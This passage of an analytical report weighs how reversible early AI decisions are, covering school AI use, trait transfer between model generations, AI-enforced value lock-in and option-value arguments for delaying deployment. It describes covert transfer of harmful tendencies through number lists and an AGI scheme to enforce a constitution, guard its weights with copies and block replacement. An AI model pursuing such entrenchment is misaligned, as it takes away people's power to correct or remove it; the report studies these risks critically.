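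Teachers led the sessions with the tutor in Sierra Leone, which probably explains some of the difference. Google was also testing its own product. A Stanford review of November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could establish cause and effect. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Trials lasting eight weeks or a term can't show the effects of twelve years of either use.

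In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). The districts can lift these rules in a day. But pupils still want to finish their homework quickly, and most can find a free chatbot outside school, so a ban may leave only unsupervised use. If the gains in Sierra Leone are real and lasting, pupils under a ban also lose some learning every year, and that loss would take as long to appear as any harm from AI.

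Either mistake is easier to repair than a missing generation of recruits, because nobody can acquire fifteen years' experience in two. An adult can still learn algebra they missed as a teenager, although they will also have learned less from later lessons that depended on it.

### Traces that pass from one model to the next

Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Sometimes they do this deliberately, through distillation, and sometimes the text is just part of the web data they collect. A training choice could therefore affect later models even after the developer has retired the model it was made for.

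Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that this can happen even when the text looks meaningless. They gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training. In another version, the first model tended to give harmful answers, and the copy acquired some of that tendency even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The transfer generally failed when the two models started from different base models. That limits the danger, but many developers build on the same few open-weight models, so their models often share a base.

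Early decisions also leave traces through ordinary published text. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that an early version sometimes behaved as if it were in a fictional scenario from one of the company's own experiments. Anthropic had published transcripts of the experiment, and they had ended up in the training data. The company noticed the problem before release.

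The experiments that cover several generations of models mostly measure quality and have little to do with values. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on the output of the one before and found that rare material gradually disappeared. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the decline stopped if developers added the generated text to the original data, which still contained the rare material, instead of replacing that data.

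A preference or goal trained into a model in 2026 may persist through many successors, but this is still conjecture. Whether it does depends on how much of the trait each generation passes on, much as a population's survival depends on how nearly each generation replaces itself. With two generations a year, a trait that loses half its strength each generation is undetectable after ten years, while one that loses only 5 per cent keeps 36 per cent of its original strength. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with experiments on a single transfer, because developers also retrain and test each new model in ways that could weaken or strengthen a trait.

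A developer can change the next training run fairly easily, but can't withdraw text that is already on the web, and can filter it only after learning what to look for. As a precaution, developers can keep the older data and a base model trained on it, which costs fairly little. They can then start again from a point before the trait appeared, though this requires a new training run.

### The ranking

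The table ranks decisions by how much people could do to remove their consequences within ten years of changing their minds, starting with those where they could do least. It doesn't rank them by harm, since a permanent consequence can be trivial. The position of training traces is a guess, because nobody knows how long they last. Giving AI systems authority over matters that officials used to decide could rank first if no one could take that authority back.

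| Decision | When the main effects show | Reversing the rule and the behaviour | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishing weights that first make a dangerous capability public | Days to years | Takedown within hours, but people keep using and altering their copies | The copies, though better defences can reduce the harm | Strong that copies persist, weaker on how much harm follows |
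| 2. Halving a profession's junior recruitment for ten years | 10 to 20 years | Posts can reopen within a year, training takes longer to rebuild | A gap in experience until year 50, unless AI fills it | The arithmetic is simple, but measured hiring cuts are much smaller |
| 3. Training a model in ways that mark its successors | Unknown | The next training run can change, but successors may keep the trait | Text on the web and models built on the same base | Single transfers shown, long persistence conjectured |
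| 4. Letting AI do pupils' schoolwork | Months in unaided tests, up to 20 years in the workforce | Schools can stop at once, pupils' habits change more slowly | Gaps in knowledge that later teaching can partly fill | Short trials with mixed results |
| 5. Banning AI in schools | Up to 20 years | The ban can end in a day, and many pupils use AI at home anyway | Missed learning that later tutoring can partly make up | The same short trials |
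| 6. Publishing a model clearly weaker than existing open ones | Little effect expected | As for the first decision | More copies, but little new capability | Fairly strong for one release, weaker for a long series |

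## Judging whether a decision could fix the long-run future

When a profession cuts junior recruitment, the gap this leaves eventually closes. Some researchers argue that AI could make other effects last as long as civilisation does. If they are right about even a few decisions, those decisions need a separate test, because a mistake in one would never correct itself with time.

### What counts as lock-in

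By the definition in *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can.

Nothing has to stay the same for this to happen. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after building AI far beyond human ability. Its system of government might change dramatically afterwards, but the range of likely futures could still be narrower than before. Since "notably uncertain" has no threshold, MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of path dependence. He cares about effects that meet three conditions:

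- **Contingent:** the effect could easily have failed to happen.
- **Persistent:** it will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, even if that is very long.
- **Predictable:** it should change today's estimate of how good the distant future will be.

China's one-child limit was contingent, since the leadership could have kept the looser limits of the 1970s. Demographers could also predict much of its effect on the age structure. But nobody has shown that the limit will make life better or worse in a thousand years, so it doesn't meet the persistence condition.

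### How an AI system could enforce a constitution

Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In MacAskill's version of the argument, one government or alliance already dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

1. **Align:** it builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
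2. **Empower:** it puts the AGI in charge of the country, or makes every military and police robot obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. These systems also stop anyone from building armed AI that is not loyal to the constitution.
3. **Copy:** it stores the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them.
4. **Check:** the enforcing systems change as they learn, so it regularly reloads the original AGI to test whether they still have the original goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

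Keeping several copies of stored data makes losing it much less likely. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of damage every month. A single copy would last about 83 years on average. If engineers keep five copies and restore any damaged ones each month to match the majority, the system fails only when at least three are damaged in the same month. The system would then fail about once in 8 million years. With seven copies, it would fail about once in 2 billion years.

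This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. It doesn't cover a flaw in the original AGI, which every copy would share, or an order from someone with the authority to change all the copies at once. Copying therefore makes the *align* step more important, because it preserves any mistakes along with the intended goal.

Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would have to verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require much better ways of reading a model's goals from its weights. Both might want such a treaty if it prevented a war. Some kinds of lock-in could be good, and Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, suggests human rights protections as a possible example, though he finds lock-in frightening by default.

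### Long-lived minds and unchallenged power

An AI-enforced constitution is one way to remove the things that have ended earlier regimes. The table, which mostly follows Karnofsky and MacAskill, shows how AI might remove each one.

| What has ended past regimes | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds don't age, and AI-driven medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New generations have different values | Whoever creates new minds chooses their preferences |
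| Governments can't see or control everything | AI systems monitor people and enforce rules |
| Inventions, disasters and mistakes upset plans | Better forecasting, and eventually nothing important left to invent |
| Rivals attack or outcompete | One power dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack |

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that can design its citizens might not need much surveillance, because it could create people who sincerely support it. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If moral views improve partly because younger generations replace older ones, parents and companies that give new minds today's moral views could stop that improvement without meaning to. People who can edit their own minds might also choose to make a religious or political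 belief unshakeable.

Competition has forced societies to change, so concentrating power could remove a source of change. Power could also stay fixed among several groups if none can conquer another. MacAskill thinks this might happen if people settle other star systems and those systems are easy to defend. The first division of territory could then last indefinitely.

### How likely lock-in is, and how it could start

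MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose only two futures are possible, one good and one bad, and they are equally likely today. To reduce the expected variance by a third, events would have to shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. That would be an enormous change for one century, but the outcome would still be far from settled.

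The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement. It depends heavily on AGI arriving, and he cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that AI begins to improve itself explosively within ten years at more than one in three. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.

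Lock-in could begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. A government might be secure for only 10 years, but use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests the framers of the US Constitution might turn out to have achieved it, if the United States builds superintelligent AI first and uses it to enforce liberal institutions.

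The argument for permanence requires a regime's risk of falling to keep shrinking quickly from one period to the next. Longer periods in power are not enough on their own. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. The regime has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years. If it faced a 10 per cent risk every decade, it would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting even 1,000 years. But even with lengthening periods, a regime that faces the same risk in each one will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

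Karnofsky adds that a society without lock-in has repeated opportunities to choose it, but may never be able to leave once it does. Even a small yearly probability of lock-in would then add up. This argument also depends on lock-in being inescapable, which critics doubt.

### Why the effects might wash out

Every regime in history has changed, including many whose rulers wanted to prevent it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, points out that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone much influence over the result. An Englishman who foresaw the industrial revolution in 1780 would have struggled to find a way to improve today's world. Some choices about major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but Garfinkel finds few other cases that have lasted even for centuries, and fewer still whose effects people could have judged correctly in advance.

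Longtermism is the view that the best choices are often those with the best effects on the very distant future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* (2023) that this holds for fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper, studies of cities in Japan and Vietnam found that heavy bombing had no detectable effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later. Some events do seem to have longer-lasting effects, such as the effect of the slave trade on trust in Africa, but few studies have found such effects, and other explanations often fit their results.

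Even if a decision's effects last, people may not know whether they will be good or bad. Forecasters have a mediocre record of predicting 20 or 30 years ahead and no record over centuries. If a decision is as likely to worsen the distant future as to improve it, the two possibilities cancel out, and people should judge the decision by its near-term effects.

MacAskill replies that past change is weak evidence if its causes are about to disappear, just as a roulette ball's unpredictable movement while the wheel spins doesn't show that it will never settle. This is a good reply to the argument from history alone, but it relies on a forecast about technology that doesn't yet exist instead of a long historical record. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats as contentious the underlying idea that societies are flexible early and rigid later.

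He also argues that many sceptics are inconsistent. An AI system that took over the world would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is already judging one lasting civilisation to be worse than another, so they can't say that nobody can make such judgements about a world led by the United States and one led by China.

That shows such judgements are allowed, but it doesn't make them accurate. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that MacAskill makes a strong case for contingency and persistence, but objects that he gives no evidence for predictability. For example, people who live for ever might cling to their prejudices, or might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. The objection is convincing for immortality, but weaker for dictatorship. MacAskill gives reasons to expect that a permanent dictator would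 be worse than average: people who seize power are more likely to be cruel, and a dictator never has to answer an opposing argument. Predictability therefore has to be checked separately for each mechanism.

### Whether single choices matter

A different objection is that larger forces determine the outcome whatever anyone decides. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, holds an extreme version of this view. Its *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can ban some technologies and promote others, but on this view that only delays the stream's arrival at the bottom, and they will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order anyway. Mechanize acknowledges that governments stopped human cloning and that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but thinks such examples make people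 seem to have more control than they do.

Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, answers that humanity could coordinate better, and that a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its path. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Mechanize and Drago, who co-founded an AI company, both have a commercial interest in how people see this question.

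The structural view deserves some weight, since China's fertility would probably have become very low even without birth limits. But it is mainly a claim about which technologies appear. Countries with very different governments all adopted electricity, and AGI could likewise be inevitable while the goals people give it and who controls it remain open. A decision about who controls AGI might therefore meet the contingency condition, but one that only brings forward by a year something that was bound to happen does not.

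### Whether the technology would give that much control

The economist Robin Hanson thinks MacAskill is too quick to infer that something long-lived will keep the same values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can be copied perfectly but still stops working well as the world around it changes. Even an immortal mind with fixed values would have to defeat all its rivals before it could impose those values. Hanson thinks this would require one AI system to get far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

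The *copy* and *check* steps partly address the point about software, because they can keep a goal from drifting. But they can't make a constitution written in 2040 fit circumstances its authors never imagined. An enforcer that interprets the constitution flexibly allows some change, while one that doesn't may govern badly and become easier to overthrow. This would matter less if there were little left to discover, because there would be fewer surprises.

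Competition is harder to dismiss as a source of change. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several AI institutions with conflicting values fought for ever, and suggested that natural selection would shape the result. Karnofsky also considers competition the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. It could still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a decisive lead, if the major powers divided up territory and kept to the agreement, or if defence became much easier than attack. All three are possible, but nobody has shown that any of them is likely. Competition could also produce a fairly predictable future, in which the most aggressive and hard-working digital minds crowd out the rest.

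MacAskill favours institutions that could limit competition between countries and give humanity time to reflect before it makes permanent choices. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to do this could lock in its own values. Crooked Timber adds that nobody has authorised MacAskill's movement to legislate for humanity.

A safety measure can therefore fail the lock-in test too, if the permanent loss it causes outweighs the risk it removes. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioweapons this century from 1 per cent to zero, but make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. If the extinction risk were 10 per cent, refusing would give only 90, so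 the government would be worth having. Evaluating a permanent restriction on AI requires the same calculation.

### Do chatbots already narrow what people believe?

Most of this debate concerns machines that nobody has built. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for a weaker process that might already have begun. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose words then help train the next model. The researchers suspected this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief that new evidence would hardly change.

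They began with a mathematical model. One AI system and N − 1 users try to estimate a number, and each user gets a stream of noisy but honest measurements. The AI learns from the users' beliefs, giving them a weight of λ1, and the users learn from the AI, giving it a weight of λ2. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions again when these come back to them. Everything depends on whether

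(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

is greater than 1. The product is the factor by which confidence multiplies on each trip round the loop. When it is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. When it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

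The condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust each individual opinion less as a group grows. The result also shows only that the final answer will be wrong, not by how much. In the basic model, the AI learns only from its users, while real systems can also learn from experiments, code and mathematics.

The team then used the small model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people and an AI authority. The simulated people took opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, then repeatedly consulted the authority and revised their views. On every topic, they ended up bunched near one end of the scale. In the run on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 over 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority. Because they used the same model for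 everyone, its biases could also have caused some of the agreement.

For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over 12 months. Their main measure was how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. By this measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users.

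They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, they found a downward bend at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

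Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as early and say they aren't sure why variety dropped. A new version may have been better at some tasks and so changed what people used it for. A randomised trial could test whether that explains the drop. Even a clear result would show only that opinions became more alike over some months, and a year of data can't show whether they would stay that way.

### Where the population comparison stops

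Population momentum ends, usually within about a lifetime, because people age and die. Each new generation also decides how many children to have, so it can change the size of the population again.

AI-enforced lock-in would stop the turnover that makes temporary effects fade. If units leave a stock at random after 40 years on average, less than 1 per cent of a temporary effect remains after two centuries. If an AI system replaces every worn-out unit with an exact copy, the effect never fades. Whether that can happen depends on engineering and politics, so it can't be determined from census or birth records.

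The population cases support the claim that early AI decisions could have effects lasting decades, but not the claim that those effects could be permanent. China's one-child policy, for example, is not evidence that an AI decision could last for a million years, because the comparison fails over such long periods.

A decision-maker can still test for lock-in by checking whether an AI system would have the four ingredients of the constitution example: a goal that nobody could amend, the power to enforce it, protection against replacement, and a way of correcting its successors if they drifted from the goal. Publishing a model's weights creates lasting copies, but it gives the model no power to stop people from choosing a better one. A court that uses AI to draft judgments is also far from lock-in as long as its judges can overrule the system and its managers can remove it. The risk is much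 greater if the system also controls the police and nobody can change it without its consent. An ordinary law against building AGI has none of these ingredients, but a treaty against building it would have all four if it were enforced by AI that no later government could switch off.

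## Putting a value on waiting

Few early AI decisions have all the ingredients of lock-in, but many have consequences that nobody can fully undo. Decision-makers can often postpone such a decision instead of saying yes or no. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when postponing is the best choice and how much it is worth.

### Why a profitable project can be worth postponing

Suppose a firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year for ever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so a firm that builds now can expect to gain $300. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that the firm should wait. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain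 is $386 in today's money.

By waiting, the firm gives up a year's sales but avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. That risk matters only because the firm can't get its $800 back. If the factory cost less than about $642, the lost sales would outweigh the losses avoided, and the firm should build at once.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already applied similar reasoning to nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They concluded that when an activity may do permanent damage, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the argument. A government can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the government learns at the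 start of the second period how much each use is worth. If B0 is the land's second-period value when preserved and B1 its value when developed, the option value of preserving it in the first period is

E[max(B0, B1)] − max(E[B0], E[B1])

where E stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what the government can expect if it chooses after learning the values, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses beforehand. The first is never smaller, because a government that has learned more can still make the choice it would have made anyway. This is true even if the government doesn't mind risk.

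Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. He showed that someone who expects to learn more should make choices today that are easier to reverse. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for this in the choices people made in an experiment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, comparing a firm's chance to invest with an option to buy a share.

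According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting has this extra value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision cannot be undone and waiting offers a chance to learn. Even then, the value can be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, option value justified preserving more forest, but it mattered much less than how the forest's benefits to the rest of the world were valued. It can also be large, as in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the cost they attached to committing before learning more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay.

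### A worked example

Suppose a company has an AI system with a 0.6 probability of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 0.4 probability of doing harm worth 120. If the company waits a year, it loses 15 per cent of the benefit.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if the system is good | 0.6 × 85 | 51 |
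| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.6 × 85 − 0.4 × 120 | 3 |
| Deploy now, with withdrawal avoiding 80 per cent of the harm | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 24 | 50.4 |

Deploying now is better on an ordinary expected-value calculation, because 12 is more than zero. But if waiting would reveal the truth, the company gives up 39 by deploying now.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the information it provides is imperfect. Suppose a year's wait exposes a harmful system with probability q and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 3 + 48q, which is more than 12 when q is above 9/48, or about 19 per cent. Here 9 is the value a company loses if it waits a year and learns nothing, and 48 is the expected harm it avoids if it learns everything. If the tests also misidentify one good system in ten as harmful, q has to be at least 29 per cent.

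The same numbers help to explain a disagreement about what option value means. Fisher's formula gives 48, because it compares waiting with information to waiting without it. The OECD's definition gives 39, because it compares waiting with information to the best choice without it, which here is to deploy now. Fisher argued that the environmental and business versions of option value are equivalent, but the OECD chapter cites a later proof that they are distinct. Someone deciding whether to wait needs the smaller number, because it accounts for what is lost by delaying.

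The last row of the table shows that being able to reverse a deployment can substitute for waiting. If the company can avoid 80 per cent of the harm by withdrawing the system, deploying now is worth about 50, almost as much as waiting for perfect information. Waiting would then be better only if it exposed at least about 94 per cent of harmful systems. A classroom chatbot may be close to this case, but an open-weight model is far from it.

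### How a long lag changes the answer

Waiting can expose a harm only if the harm appears during the wait, perhaps in a trial or after someone else's release. Suppose a harmful system is equally likely to show its harm in each year. Waiting a year then exposes 39 per cent of harmful systems if the harm takes two years to appear on average, but 5 per cent if it takes 20. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the average lag is less than about five years. Waiting longer doesn't help if each further year loses another 15 per cent of the benefit.

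A long lag therefore weakens the case for simply waiting, even though it makes a mistake more serious. If China's leaders had delayed the one-child limit by two years, the delay would not have shown them the shortage of young women, because children born under the limit took about two decades to grow up.

The lag also makes withdrawal less effective. If people notice the harm so late that withdrawal avoids only 20 per cent of it, deploying now is worth about 22 instead of 50.

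Delay can still be useful if people use it for something other than watching for harm. Chinese officials could have asked, before any births, which parents would want to select a baby's sex. Developers can also use the time to make a system safer. If a year of this work lowers the chance of harm from 40 per cent to below about 36 per cent, waiting is better than deploying now, even if the company never learns whether its system is harmful.

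### Gradual adoption across an economy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without one makes people more optimistic that it never will. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

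A sector should switch when its yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected yearly loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the loss that would follow. The sectors with the least potential for damage reach this point first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and people discount future income at 4 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

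The technology that improves faster takes longer to adopt for two reasons. It becomes more capable, so a disaster would do more damage. And when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, a short delay gives up only a small share of the total benefit over time.

But solving the model with the same numbers shows that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower one, because its benefits justify the risk sooner. Only the more dangerous sectors should wait longer for the faster technology than for the slower one.

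The 40 and 60 years are not a sensible timetable for AI, because the model assumes that people learn about the risk at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They therefore become more optimistic during the first 9 or 18 years, when no sector is using it. In reality, people would learn much less about a technology nobody was using. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and accept that early use could increase the risks or help people learn.

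Acemoglu and Lensman's argument about firms is more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. A tax set at the same rate for every sector may not fix this, because some sectors can do great harm to society while bearing little of it themselves. They show that temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors can be better than leaving firms alone.

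### Trying a system before committing to it

A firm can also run a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that chooses between deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting. If the firm deploys now, it earns money straight away but benefits only partly from any later improvement in AI, because its system is built around today's models. A pilot earns nothing at first but teaches the firm how to use AI, and the firm can still decide against full deployment. If the firm waits, it spends nothing but learns nothing about its own work.

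Suppose AI is currently worth 100 a year to a firm, and full deployment costs 150. A system installed now will get a fifth of next year's improvement in AI. A pilot costs 30 and makes the firm 20 per cent better at using AI. The table gives the expected value of each choice over two years, without discounting.

| What AI is worth next year, with equal chances | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
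| 100 or 200 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 200 or 400 | 90 | 180 | 150 |

The firm should deploy now if progress is slow and run a pilot if progress is fast. Tewari uses the term "AI waiting paradox" to describe how better prospects for AI can be a reason to delay full deployment. The paradox disappears if the firm can upgrade easily. In the second row, deploying now becomes the best choice once the installed system captures more than 65 per cent of the improvement.

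Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the model covers only what a company gains for itself, leaving out competitors and harm to anyone else. It is useful here mainly because it distinguishes running a pilot from waiting. Uncertainty can make both more valuable, but a firm learns about its own work only by running the pilot.

### When a rival won't wait

Suppose the harm in the worked example is 200 instead of 120. Deploying is then worth −20, so a developer with no rivals should not deploy. Suppose also that a rival is about to deploy a system with the same odds. Whoever goes first gets the whole benefit, but a catastrophe would harm both developers equally. Going first is still worth −20, but holding back is worth −80, because the developer gets none of the benefit and still faces a 40 per cent chance of losing 200.

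Going first is better by 60, and the difference would still be 60 if the harm were 2,000. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) uses this result to explain why the United States and China might both race towards AGI despite fearing a catastrophe. Each developer faces the same expected harm from a catastrophe whoever deploys first, so that harm doesn't affect its choice between going first and waiting. Waiting normally protects an investor from a costly mistake, but here the rival makes the same mistake anyway.

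In this model, the race does not slow when a limited disaster convinces everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. It can even speed up if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, because each then has more reason to finish first.

Tan suggests several ways to make waiting worthwhile again. If the two sides agreed to share the benefit equally, neither would gain by going first. If a developer could verify that its rival was years behind, it could safely take more time.

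Another proposal is to make whoever deploys first liable for a catastrophe. Tan's formula for the necessary liability gives zero when the winner takes everything, which can't be right, since that is when the pressure to race is strongest. For a developer to deploy only when society as a whole would benefit, its liability would have to equal the full cost of the catastrophe to society, which no company could pay.

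The model also assumes that the rival will deploy just as hastily if the first developer holds back. If the rival instead took its time, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 40 to 10 per cent, holding back would be worth −20, the same as going first. Competition therefore removes the option to wait only when one side's restraint has little effect on what the other does, and developers have an obvious interest in believing that it has little effect.

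### Whether the law or the technology should wait

Option value can support opposite policies, depending on which step people regard as hard to undo. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, uses it to argue against early AI laws, because a regulator that waits can still act later with better information, while a hasty law may solve the wrong problem. Rinehart adds that in the meantime the United States can rely on more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

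The argument for waiting is strongest when a law is hard to repeal and the harm is easy to repair. Laws can be hard to repeal, and China's one-child limit lasted 35 years. The economist Sims writes that in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility can justify a weaker policy than would otherwise be best, and that this effect is often larger than that of irreversible damage. But while a government waits, developers may publish model weights or employers may close their training schemes, and the government can't easily reverse those actions either. The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate change, where both the money spent on prevention and the warming are hard to reverse.

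Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but think they have to pay to keep the option of regulating later. An agency may need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and obtain legal powers. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late to respond well. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to start now on measures that cost companies little:

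- reporting rules, so that officials learn about the most advanced models
- audits that check whether companies follow their own safety plans
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken
- more government testing of models and more support for independent testers
- legal definitions that an agency can update without a new law

Their example of the last of these is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

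Winter and Bullock are more convincing than Rinehart on this point, because an agency without staff or information doesn't really have the option to act later. Existing law helps with familiar harms such as fraud, but it does less to help officials learn what a new model can do. Winter and Bullock go too far, though, when they say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on such preparation. They would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money on a given measure, because the stakes are so high. But governments can carry out only so many measures well, so they have to compare each one with other ways of reducing the same risk.

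People who want to slow AI development apply the argument to the technology itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when such a delay would be worthwhile. Gan's scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

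A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about one per cent, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival doesn't catch up. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer puts all its computing power into this research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17. Development may take at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

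One policy that can work is to do safety research first and then follow the development path the company would otherwise have taken. The company's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, and all of the value they would have received in the first two years.

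A delay of about a year is clearly worthwhile on these figures, but they come from a small group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. As in the worked example, delay is valuable only if people learn or fix something in the meantime.

### The lives and benefits that delay costs

Waiting can also lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far beyond human ability might cure most diseases and stop ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

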